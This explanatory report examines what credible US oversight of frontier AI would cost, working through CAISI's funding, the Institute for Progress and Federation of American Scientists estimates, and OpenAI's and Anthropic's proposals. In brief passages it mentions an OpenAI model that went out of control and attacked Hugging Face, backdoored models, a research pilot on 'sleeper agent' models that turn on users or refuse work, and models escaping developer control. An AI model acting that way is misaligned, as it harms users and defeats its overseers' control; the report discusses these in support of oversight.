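# How much money and staff credible oversight of frontier AI would need

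## What frontier AI oversight involves and how its cost is counted

Frontier AI oversight is the external checking of the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, and of the companies that build them, called frontier developers. Much of the work is running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Proposed budgets for a US government body able to do this work range from about $20 million to more than $150 million a year. Comparisons with the agencies that oversee nuclear reactors and aircraft suggest it would need far more.

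The United States already has a small body of this kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and it took the name CAISI in June 2025.

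### CAISI's money and position

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. It had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some sources put the figure at about $15 million. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news outlet Transformer, includes a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology, and counts it as $5 million a year for two years. The higher figure better reflects what CAISI can spend now, but the loan runs out, so the lower figure is a better guide to what it can plan on.

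The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), while Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The two sources probably agree on UK AISI's budget and differ on CAISI's, because eight times $10 million and almost six times $15 million both come to between $80 million and $90 million.

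CAISI's standing weakened over 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting director since. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In September President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*), and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month CNA carried a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office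 of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, so the lawmakers who set the center's budget are also about to change (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

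### What makes oversight credible

Almost any office with a few testers and a computing budget can claim to oversee AI, so "credible" oversight has to be defined by conditions that an outsider could check. Four conditions are enough: the overseer can reach its own finding about a model, it does so without relying on the developer's account, the finding comes in time to affect the release, and someone is required to act on it.

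An overseer's ability to check a developer's claims independently depends largely on access. The Associated Press noted that frontier developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can dispense with their evaluations. The same article gives an example from Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on testing AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own). Older methods would ask an agent to book a flight and then check whether the booking existed. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, and someone would have to examine every step to find it. An overseer therefore needs the full records and people or software to review them, which costs more than checking final answers.

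An overseer's superiors can also compromise the independence of its findings, which is the worry about the White House and CAISI. The four conditions don't include publication, because a confidential finding can still delay a release. But outsiders have little way of telling whether an overseer that publishes nothing meets the four conditions.

Timely review depends on staff more than it may seem. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the American AI Security Act, would make review compulsory and give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to complete it, with a possible 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that if the government misses its deadline,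 the developer may release the model anyway. Under that rule, a shortage of reviewers can have much the same effect as an approval. An agency with one review team and two new models in the same month has to examine both in less depth or leave one unreviewed.

CAISI falls short most clearly on the duty to act. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier developers is legally obliged to listen to it. In 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

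UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, yet the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. Developers can therefore act on findings without being legally required to. This practice is useful, but a developer can drop it when a release is urgent, which is when oversight matters most. A bigger budget would pay for better and faster findings, but it would not fix that problem by itself.

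### The work and three levels of mandate

The first cost is building evaluations. This is still partly research, because there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Running the evaluations takes engineers, computing power and, for tests that touch on weapons or espionage, people with security clearances. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers.

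Reviewing a safety plan means reading what a developer has promised about testing and safeguards and judging whether it would work. An inspection checks whether staff follow the plan, which requires visiting the company and examining its records and systems. This difference currently matters in the United States, where Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 to police themselves under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor what they do.

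Investigations are harder to budget for, because nobody knows how many incidents a year will bring. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. One House bill would create a board to establish the causes of major cyber and AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would need a majority vote to open each case and could not make or enforce rules. Enforcement is a separate expense, and it requires lawyers, hearings and evidence that can survive a court challenge.

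How much of this work a body must do depends on its mandate, which can sit at one of three levels.

An adviser tests models by agreement with their developers and reports what it finds. CAISI is an adviser and remains one under the June executive order, which explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. An adviser can operate on almost any budget because it chooses its own workload. With less money, it tests fewer models or tests them less thoroughly.

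A body that reviews models before release has to examine every model the law covers, and do so by a deadline. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA this role, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. The number of models and the length of the deadline, neither of which the reviewer controls, determine the minimum staff it needs.

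A continuing supervisor with enforcement powers also works between releases, writing rules, inspecting, investigating and penalizing violations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does much of this for cars. It sets national safety standards, and its researchers crash-test vehicles and publish the data. No US body has such a mandate for frontier AI.

Some proposals fall between these levels because they rely on delegation, in which a regulator supervises checks done by a company's own staff or a private body. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license and oversee private auditors, called independent verification organizations, that would assess frontier developers. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Under delegation, the government does not pay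 for much of the testing, so total spending can be large even when the public budget is modest.

### How to read a budget figure

People cite three kinds of figure as CAISI's budget. The first is the president's request to Congress, which for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. The second is an authorization, the amount a law permits the government to spend. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year, and the House science panel advanced it on June 25, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The third is an appropriation, the amount Congress provides, which is still $10 million for CAISI.

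Only an appropriation pays salaries, and even an appropriation may not guarantee a fixed amount. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less than that on CAISI and still comply. In a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups count the $10 million as part of the $55 million.

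Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by mid-November. The government was running on a continuing resolution set to expire on December 11, according to *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that generally holds agencies near the previous year's spending.

Estimates also mix yearly operating costs, which cover salaries, rent and computing time, with one-time set-up costs, such as building a secure computing facility. Staff are usually the main operating cost, and agencies count them in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each work full-time for six months make one FTE. An employee's loaded cost is the yearly total of salary, benefits, office space and overhead.

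A hypothetical testing body employs 40 FTEs at a loaded cost of $300,000 each, or $12 million a year. It spends another $3 million a year on computing, which brings its operating cost to $15 million a year. In its first year, it also builds a secure facility for $20 million. An advocate could truthfully put its annual cost at $35 million (the first year), $15 million (each later year) or $19 million (the average over the first five years).

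In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $16.053 million more for AI and lists 34 new positions but only 25 new FTEs. The difference is probably due to hiring time, since 34 people each working about nine months of the first year would add up to 25 FTEs. The request comes to about $472,000 per position or $642,000 per FTE. Neither number is a loaded cost, because the money presumably also has to cover computing and outside contracts. In the same submission, NIST's routine measurement services come to about $282,000 per FTE. Using a typical government cost per head to estimate an AI body's budget could therefore produce a figure that is much too low.

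Kratsios told the House science panel in July that the experts who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector and that the government should recruit them for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short stays might make the pay gap easier to accept, but they would also add recruitment and training costs.

### The headline figures

The table lists the main official and legislative sums for CAISI, with UK AISI for comparison. An outside estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, ranges from $26 million to $84 million a year, which covers most of the range between the president's request and the largest bill.

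| Figure | Date | Dollars a year | Staff | Mandate assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI appropriation | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Under a third of UK AISI's | Adviser | FedScoop; Transformer for staff |
| CAISI appropriation plus loan | 2026 | About $15 million | As above | Adviser | Transformer |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | June 2026 | $20 million | No figure reported | Adviser, with its role written into law | FedScoop |
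| President's request | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 34 new positions (25 FTEs) | Adviser | House Science Committee; NIST for staff |
| UK AISI | 2026 | About $80 million to $90 million | More than three times CAISI's | Adviser | Calculated from Associated Press and Transformer |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 2026 | $100 million | No figure reported | Adviser that also licenses private auditors | Transformer |

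The $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act matches a ceiling that House procedure imposed on the bill, so it is a poor guide to what people think CAISI needs. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told the July hearing that the real need is "closer to $100 million a year". Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better and a little more of it. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November that House Republicans hope to pass a bill with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 before the new Congress sits on January 3. That bill would give no power to hold back a model, and nothing in the table would pay for compulsory review before release.

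## The Institute for Progress estimate of $26 million to $84 million a year

In May 2026, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress published a cost estimate for the work that the Trump administration has already given CAISI. They listed the center's tasks, estimated how many people the tasks would take, and added up the cost of staff, computing and outside contracts. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million, compared with about $15 million in fiscal 2026. In both versions, the center would advise but have no power over developers.

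### The tasks behind the figures

The tasks come from the AI Action Plan, which the administration released in July 2025, and the June 2025 announcement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its current mandate. The plan has no legal force. As Weinbaum and Tellis point out, it uses "should" rather than "shall", so agencies may leave any of it undone.

They sorted the tasks into four workstreams. The largest is developing evaluations and standards. Its staff would work out how to test whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, or whether a foreign model contains a backdoor (a hidden flaw that an attacker can exploit). They would also write guidance on topics such as secure government data centers. Another team would run the evaluations and track AI progress in the United States and abroad. Of the two smaller workstreams, one covers working with industry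 and foreign governments, and the other covers recruiting AI experts into government.

The table gives the staff cost of each workstream in the equipped version. The number of people is that cost divided by $351,360 per person.

| Workstream | Staff cost a year | People | Limited CAISI | Equipped CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 | No hackathons or joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | A small team for both |
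| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | Basic evaluations and baseline standards | All the evaluation and standards work in the plan |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 | Core tests on new models; basic research on foreign AI | More tests, run more often; help for intelligence agencies in deciding what to collect |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 | Biannual meetings, a small standards team and a contact point for industry | Teams large enough to lead on international standards and coordinate with industry |

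Both versions of the center include the tests that matter most for oversight. The limited center would test new American and foreign models for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber vulnerabilities, backdoors and Chinese Communist Party propaganda. But it would have little capacity for a planned clearinghouse through which banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another. It also could not add AI incidents to industry's response standards or actively protect American AI companies' intellectual property.

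Much of the additional $58 million would therefore pay for diplomacy, intelligence support and industry coordination. About three-quarters of the equipped center's workstream staff would build evaluations and standards, run tests or monitor the field. If the other costs were divided in proportion to staff, those 109 people would account for about $62 million of the budget. That is a reasonable starting estimate for an organization that would only test frontier models independently, although it still includes work on standards and foreign AI.

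### From people to dollars

Weinbaum and Tellis start with a salary of $195,200, the 2025 Washington rate for the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the federal government's general pay scale. They multiply this by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives $351,360 per employee, and round that to about $350,000. They took the multiplier from NIST's fiscal 2025 budget documents, where the agency's spending, excluding grants and outside contracts, was 1.78 times its salaries.

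The estimate then adds leaders, operations staff, people to brief officials and other support staff. It uses a ratio of roughly one support employee for every 6 to 10 technical staff, in line with UK AISI and METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Other overhead adds 10% to staff costs. Contracts and grants add 10% of the new total, and computing adds 8% of that same total.

A public spreadsheet accompanies the estimate, but a reader can also rebuild the total from the published text and one later figure. The four workstreams sum to $52.0 million, which pays for 148 people at $351,360 each. Dividing each workstream's cost by $351,360 gives almost exact whole numbers, a good sign that the Institute for Progress multiplied headcount by that amount. In an August 2026 report on the automation of AI research, the institute put the equipped center's total staff at 184, which leaves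 36 support staff.

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workstream staff | 148 × $351,360 | $52.0 million |
| Support staff | 36 × $351,360 | $12.6 million |
| Other overhead | 10% of staff costs | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1 million |
| Computing | 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7 million |
| Total | | $83.9 million |

The total matches, but the number of support staff does not fit the stated ratio of one for every 6 to 10 other staff. Thirty-six support staff for 148 others is about one for every four. The stated ratio would mean 15 to 25 support staff and a total budget of roughly $74 million to $79 million. Perhaps the authors applied the ratio separately to different kinds of support, such as leadership and operations, but they do not explain the difference. It amounts to $5 million to $10 million a year, too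 little to change the estimate much.

Applying the same steps in reverse to the limited center's $26 million gives a staff of about 57. In both versions, the budget is about $456,000 per employee, including contracts and computing. NIST's fiscal 2027 request for new AI money comes to about $472,000 per position, so the estimate is close to what the government expects to pay.

The multiplier drawn from NIST's accounts may be too high, because NIST's laboratories maintain scientific instruments that an AI testing center would not need. It may also already include some of the overhead that the extra 10% is meant to cover. Without that 10%, the total falls to about $76 million.

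Computing could raise the total. The Institute for Progress budgets it at 8% of payroll without giving a reason, and payroll is an odd basis because the computing bill depends on how many tests the center runs and how long each one takes. The Institute itself explains that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software and tools around it, so testers have to try many arrangements to find out what the model can do at its best. Doubling the computing budget would add $5.7 million. The published breakdown also has no line for set-up costs such as a secure facility, though the equipped center would work with classified information.

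The headcount matters more than any of these percentages, and it is harder to check. Weinbaum and Tellis explain in detail what a person costs but say much less about why building evaluations takes 70 people and not 40 or 120. They consulted people at leading evaluation organizations and compared their staffing figures with those of peers, including UK AISI, rather than calculating headcount from the number of models and the hours needed to test each one. Their $84 million falls within the $80 million to $90 million range for UK AISI's budget, but this is weak confirmation because UK AISI was one of their benchmarks.

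### The $850 million comparison

The Institute for Progress also says the United States would spend $850 million a year on its AI evaluation center if it matched the share of the government budget that the UK spends on its own. That is about ten times the upper end of the institute's own estimate, and it appears to be more than twice what the comparison supports.

UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, or about 0.005% of the UK's total public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion to £1.4 trillion. The same share of the US federal government's roughly $7 trillion in annual spending would be between $330 million and $360 million. The gap is not due to exchange rates, because a share of a budget is the same in any currency.

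The authors do not state which budgets they used. With the totals above, the answer would be $850 million only if UK AISI's budget were about £160 million a year. They may have divided UK AISI's budget by a narrower British total, such as the money that departments control directly, which leaves out state pensions and debt interest, and then applied the resulting share to all US federal spending. That would inflate the answer, but this explanation is only a guess.

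Even $340 million would be a poor target. UK public spending includes schools and other services that state and local governments largely fund in the United States, so the two totals do not cover the same things. More importantly, the cost of testing a model does not rise with the size of the tester's government. UK AISI and CAISI examine some of the same models, and a thorough cyber evaluation takes about as much work in London as in Washington. A better argument for spending more in the United States is that most of the leading developers are there, so a US body would have more companies to visit and deal with. That supports hiring extra staff for particular jobs, but not a budget four times as large.

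On whether the country can afford the money, the institute also notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet and less than an hour of the Department of War's budget. The sum is larger relative to NIST's budget. The agency's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and its leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of that. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million entirely from this account would take about 9% of the discretionary part, and the money would have to come from other NIST work.

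### Pay, lasting tests and help from other agencies

Weinbaum and Tellis apply a GS-15 salary to everyone. They chose that level because they think CAISI must pay its scientists and engineers at least that much to attract and keep them. They acknowledge that it is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior technical staff, and these errors partly cancel out. They expect CAISI to use special hiring authorities to pay senior researchers and team leaders more.

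The salary in the estimate is modest even compared with what the institute itself offers. That same month, the institute advertised in its newsletter, *IFP Update* (2026), for a software engineer at $165,000 to $245,000. The middle of that range is about $10,000 above the salary in the estimate, and AI companies generally pay far more than think tanks do. Each additional $10,000 in average salary would cost the equipped center $1.8 million in pay alone, or $4.3 million if all its other costs rose in proportion. If Congress did not provide the extra money, the center would probably have vacancies or less experienced testers, even though its budget would still look adequate.

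The assumption about how long evaluations last is more doubtful. According to the Institute for Progress, tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could hire most of its engineers early and later move them to other work, such as running the tests. The institute offers no evidence that tests last this long, and AI's recent progress counts against it. *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a widening gap between the speed of AI progress and people's ability to measure and manage it.

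The Institute for Progress reported in August that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, models three years from now would handle tasks about 35 times as long as today's, and a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year would probably be too easy.

Some tests would last longer. A test of whether a model can guide a novice through one particular dangerous procedure remains useful until nearly all new models pass it. But officials would then want to know about the next danger, and someone would have to build a test for that. Suppose half of the 70 people who develop evaluations had to keep rebuilding them instead of moving on to running tests as planned. Hiring 35 others to run the tests would cost about $16 million a year and raise the equipped center's annual cost to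 around $100 million.

Weinbaum and Tellis also expect the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop evaluations for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, because those departments already employ the specialists. This is more sensible than duplicating a nuclear weapons laboratory inside NIST. But the specialists' time would come out of other agencies' budgets, so the total public cost of the work would be higher than $84 million.

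Relying on other agencies can also cause delays. According to the same report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. A center with 30 days to examine a model cannot wait that long for a partner. CAISI has been recruiting cyber and biosecurity experts and structural biologists, according to ExecutiveGov, so it seems to want some of this knowledge in-house.

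Testing for backdoors and for resistance to attack is still an open research problem, and the Institute for Progress believes that CAISI could add many more people to it before the benefits tailed off. The estimate also saves money here by keeping staff numbers low, because outside researchers can do much of the work. The Institute assigned few people to testing general capabilities as well, since companies already do this well. This second saving carries a risk for an overseer that must reach its own findings, because the overseer would depend on developers for general test results. The Institute partly concedes this, and says that CAISI should still run and review some of these tests as an independent evaluator.

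### The duties the estimate leaves out

Neither version of CAISI includes inspectors, investigators or enforcement lawyers, because the Institute for Progress priced the tasks in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement, and those tasks include no power to enforce anything. That is also why the estimate sets aside no staff for compulsory reviews with a deadline. The 39 people who monitor AI and run evaluations would also study foreign AI and work with intelligence agencies. If a thorough review took 13 of them a full month, reviewing three models at once would require all 39 to drop their other work.

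By August, the Institute for Progress was describing $84 million as a minimum. Its report on automated AI research argued that planning and managing a response would probably require "substantially greater capacity and resources". The report also proposed new work for CAISI, including placing its staff inside frontier developers, organizing a group of outside evaluators, and paying developers to do safety and security research. It did not estimate what any of this would cost.

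Placing staff inside companies is the easiest of these to estimate. The August report names seven leading US developers, so placing three CAISI employees at each would take 21 people. At the equipped center's average of $456,000 per employee, they would cost about $9.6 million a year. Subsidizing the developers' safety research could cost far more, because that research needs expensive computing and the report sets no limit on the subsidy.

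The same report argues that CAISI's autonomy and way of working matter more than its size, and recommends a direct line from the center to a senior White House or cabinet official. That might lead senior officials to consider the center's findings, but developers would still be free to ignore them.

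## The Federation of American Scientists plan and what other advocates ask for

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposes a more expensive plan than the Institute for Progress's. It would turn CAISI into a larger body called "CAISI+", which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and another $67 million to $155 million a year to operate. The plan includes a computing facility secure enough to hold a frontier model and a duty to advise the president in an AI emergency, neither of which the Institute for Progress priced. Most other advocates give a round number or no number.

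### What the CAISI+ budget would pay for

CAISI+ would have separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. The research directorate would work on keeping AI systems secure, under human control and faithful to their intended goals, and would fund such work elsewhere. The center would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. The table shows how the Federation of American Scientists divides the whole staff by function, and how many people each function would have in a hypothetical staff of 160.

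| Function | Main work | Share of staff | People, out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Evaluations and safety research | 40–60% | 64–96 |
| Security operations | Simulated attacks, tests for misuse and weapons, security management | 25–35% | 40–56 |
| Policy and strategy | Leadership, risk assessment, work with other agencies and governments | 10–15% | 16–24 |
| Support | Legal work, purchasing, computing infrastructure, administration | 15–20% | 24–32 |

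The shares cannot all be at the top of their ranges, because they would add up to 130%. If research and security operations both count as technical, technical staff make up 65% to 75% of the total, so a center with 80 to 150 technical staff would have roughly 107 to 231 people. Its budget would then be $545,000 to $775,000 per employee, compared with about $456,000 in the Institute for Progress estimate. If only research counts as technical, the center would have 133 to 375 people, and its cost per employee could be about the same as in the Institute's estimate.

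On the first reading, staff would take up about three-fifths of the $67 million budget and about half of the $155 million one, assuming the Institute for Progress's figure of $351,360 per person. The rest presumably covers the secure facility's running costs, additional computing and grants to outside researchers.

The set-up cost widens the gap between the two estimates. The Federation wants Congress to authorize the center for an initial five years. Spread over that period, the set-up cost would add $31 million to $55 million a year, for an annual total of $98 million to $210 million.

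All of this money would come from new appropriations. If Congress provided too little, the Federation of American Scientists suggests raising more through a NIST foundation and offsetting some costs through partnerships with technology companies. That would make the center easier to afford but less independent, because it might test some of those companies. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also asks for guaranteed minimum sums within existing appropriations. Such a minimum would have mattered in 2026, when the spending law set a maximum for CAISI but no minimum. The summary also proposes exempting sensitive commercial information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The exemption would give developers confidentiality but make it harder for outsiders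 to judge the center's work.

### What the set-up money buys

The set-up money is mainly for a small, very secure computing facility. Some evaluations require full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the government has to run its own copy. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model too. The facility would also hold sensitive test material, such as questions about nuclear weapons design. The Federation of American Scientists therefore wants a site with no connection to outside networks, built to Security Level 5, the research organization RAND's standard for resisting attacks by the most capable foreign governments.

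The memo cites an estimate that a cluster for this purpose needs 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the cluster would cost about $6 million to $26 million. Most of the $155 million to $275 million would therefore have to go to the building and its security.

Security work on this scale can easily overrun its budget, and the Federation expected the facility to require new research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, however, concludes that builders could reach Security Level 5 today with proven technologies, in a data center that only runs finished models. The design depends on fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. These limits would slow testers who need to try a model with many different tools, so security would also add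 some staff time later.

The Federation concedes that CAISI+ would need a secure facility to hold model weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, and that not having one would severely limit its ability to evaluate frontier models. It could still test models running on the developers' computers, but the developers would control much of what it could see.

Until the facility is ready, the plan relies on classified computing at the Energy Department's laboratories. The Pentagon probably has little classified computing power to lend. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), an issue brief for the America First Policy Institute, US Central Command acquired 28 high-end chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with that much computing power on classified networks. Even the smallest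 cluster in the CAISI+ plan would have more than four times as many chips.

Under the plan, construction would begin 12 to 18 months in, and the whole center would reach full capacity by early 2027. CAISI still receives $10 million a year, so the center can no longer meet that date.

### The emergency role

The law would make the CAISI+ director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. CAISI has no such standing now, and Transformer described it as only peripherally involved in the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos model.

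The staffing split has no separate line for emergencies. Staffing one emergency desk around the clock would take 168 hours a week, which is a little over four full-time jobs, or roughly five once leave and training are included. Two desks would need about 10 people and add about $4.6 million a year at the Institute for Progress's average cost per employee.

The specialists the watch staff would call in are a bigger expense. Judging whether a model has escaped its developer's control, for example, would take the same experts who evaluate models before release. If a center has no spare experts, an emergency stops its other reviews. The Federation of American Scientists partly allows for this by suggesting that core evaluation come first and full emergency response later. It also suggests exploring a government reserve of computing power for crises.

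The director would have access to the president but no power over developers. The Federation asks the White House to study whether the government needs further powers, including compulsory access to models and the right to demand evidence after an incident. The $67 million to $155 million does not appear to cover the staff who would use those powers.

### Requests from other think tanks

In the America First Policy Institute brief, Mahmood asks Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. At the Institute for Progress's average cost per person, that would pay for about 110 to 220 people, compared with the 20 to 30 full-time employees Mahmood counts now. Mahmood justifies the figure with international comparisons rather than a staffing plan. CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2024, while Canada had committed $36 million to its institute, Singapore $39 million and the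 UK more than $330 million. Those totals cover different numbers of years, so they show that CAISI is small but not how much it should spend each year.

Mahmood also shows why the money might pay for fewer experts than it seems to. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies is more than $500,000, while the main federal pay scale stops at $195,200. One of the brief's remedies would let an agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range. Paying 20 people $500,000 each would cost about $6.1 million a year more than paying them the federal maximum, before benefits and overhead. A $50 million budget could cover that, but the 20 salaries would total $10 million, as much as CAISI's entire current appropriation.

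This version of CAISI would test models for national security risks, but it would also do a good deal for AI companies. It would act as a "front door" through which they could ask the government for help, including deregulation, and it would promote American AI exports and oppose foreign rules that burden American firms, such as the EU AI Act. Part of the $50 million to $100 million would therefore pay for promoting the industry, and staff would have to scrutinize companies they were also helping.

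Support on the political right for a bigger CAISI goes beyond one think tank. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls for more capacity and praises the center's current focus.

Research programs can cost far more than any of these budgets. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, asks for a $250 million pilot on a single danger, that a model will suddenly turn on its users or refuse to do its job. The pilot would test leading developers' models for this and look for ways to prevent it, and could grow into a program costing billions. It would cost about three times the Institute's yearly budget for an equipped CAISI. This suggests that an oversight budget should list research separately, because testing has a definite workload but research can absorb almost any sum.

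### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it "sufficient funding", without naming a sum. CAISI would develop safety standards, certify private assessors and give grants to organizations that want to become assessors. It would also work out how to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Once it had enough expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before their release, and developers could not opt out.

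The Institute for Progress's $84 million center would not conduct compulsory reviews or certify private assessors. It would have other duties that OpenAI's blueprint leaves out, but a center that did everything in the blueprint well would probably cost at least as much.

OpenAI's plan would place real burdens on the company, including annual outside audits and penalties for breaking the rules. The company would also benefit, because one federal law would replace state laws on frontier safety, and CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

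In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that this makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. She proposes no budget, but uses the $100 million a year in a draft House bill as a reference point. She argues that expert staff and classified computing facilities would be the hardest things to pay for. Ordinary computing would be a smaller problem, because running a finished model costs far less than training one.

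She also questions the need for an industry of private assessors. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many assessments to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to organize and easier to keep independent, since a private assessor depends on fees from the company it assesses. Private assessment firms would lose business if governments did the assessments, while OpenAI's approach would create a market for them.

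A simple calculation supports her point about scale. If five developers each submitted four models a year, and each review took 13 people one month, the center would need an average of about 22 full-time reviewers, costing roughly $10 million a year. But developers choose their own release dates, so several models could arrive at once. If three arrived in the same month, the center would need 39 reviewers, costing nearly $18 million a year, and many of them would have less to do in quieter months.

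The rule for missed deadlines therefore affects the budget as well as safety. If an unfinished review means automatic release, the center has to employ enough people for its busiest month. Khan instead suggests a time-limited extension, which would let the center hire for something closer to its average workload and work through a backlog, though developers would sometimes have to wait.

### A power to block releases

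Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic published its own framework and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Khan, Anthropic wants a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This is close to licensing, because a developer would need to pass the government's tests to keep a model on the market. Khan mentions no budget for the testing regime.

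The power to block would raise the cost of each review. A company that lost months of revenue over a failed test would have good reason to challenge the result, so the government would need stronger evidence and lawyers to defend it. If that doubled the staff for each review in the example above, the average would rise to about 43 reviewers and $20 million a year, before any spending on lawyers. The reviews would still be a modest part of a $100 million budget. Writing the rules, checking compliance after release and handling appeals could cost more, but those costs depend on details that a short proposal doesn't specify.

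Anthropic could gain from such a system if it forced rivals that spent less on safety to catch up. It might also prefer regular tests to the export controls that the Commerce Department used against its models in 2026. New companies would probably struggle most under the system. Khan warns that even OpenAI's milder requirements could impose an entry cost on startups trying to reach the frontier, depending on which models the requirements cover and who pays.

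### The case for starting small

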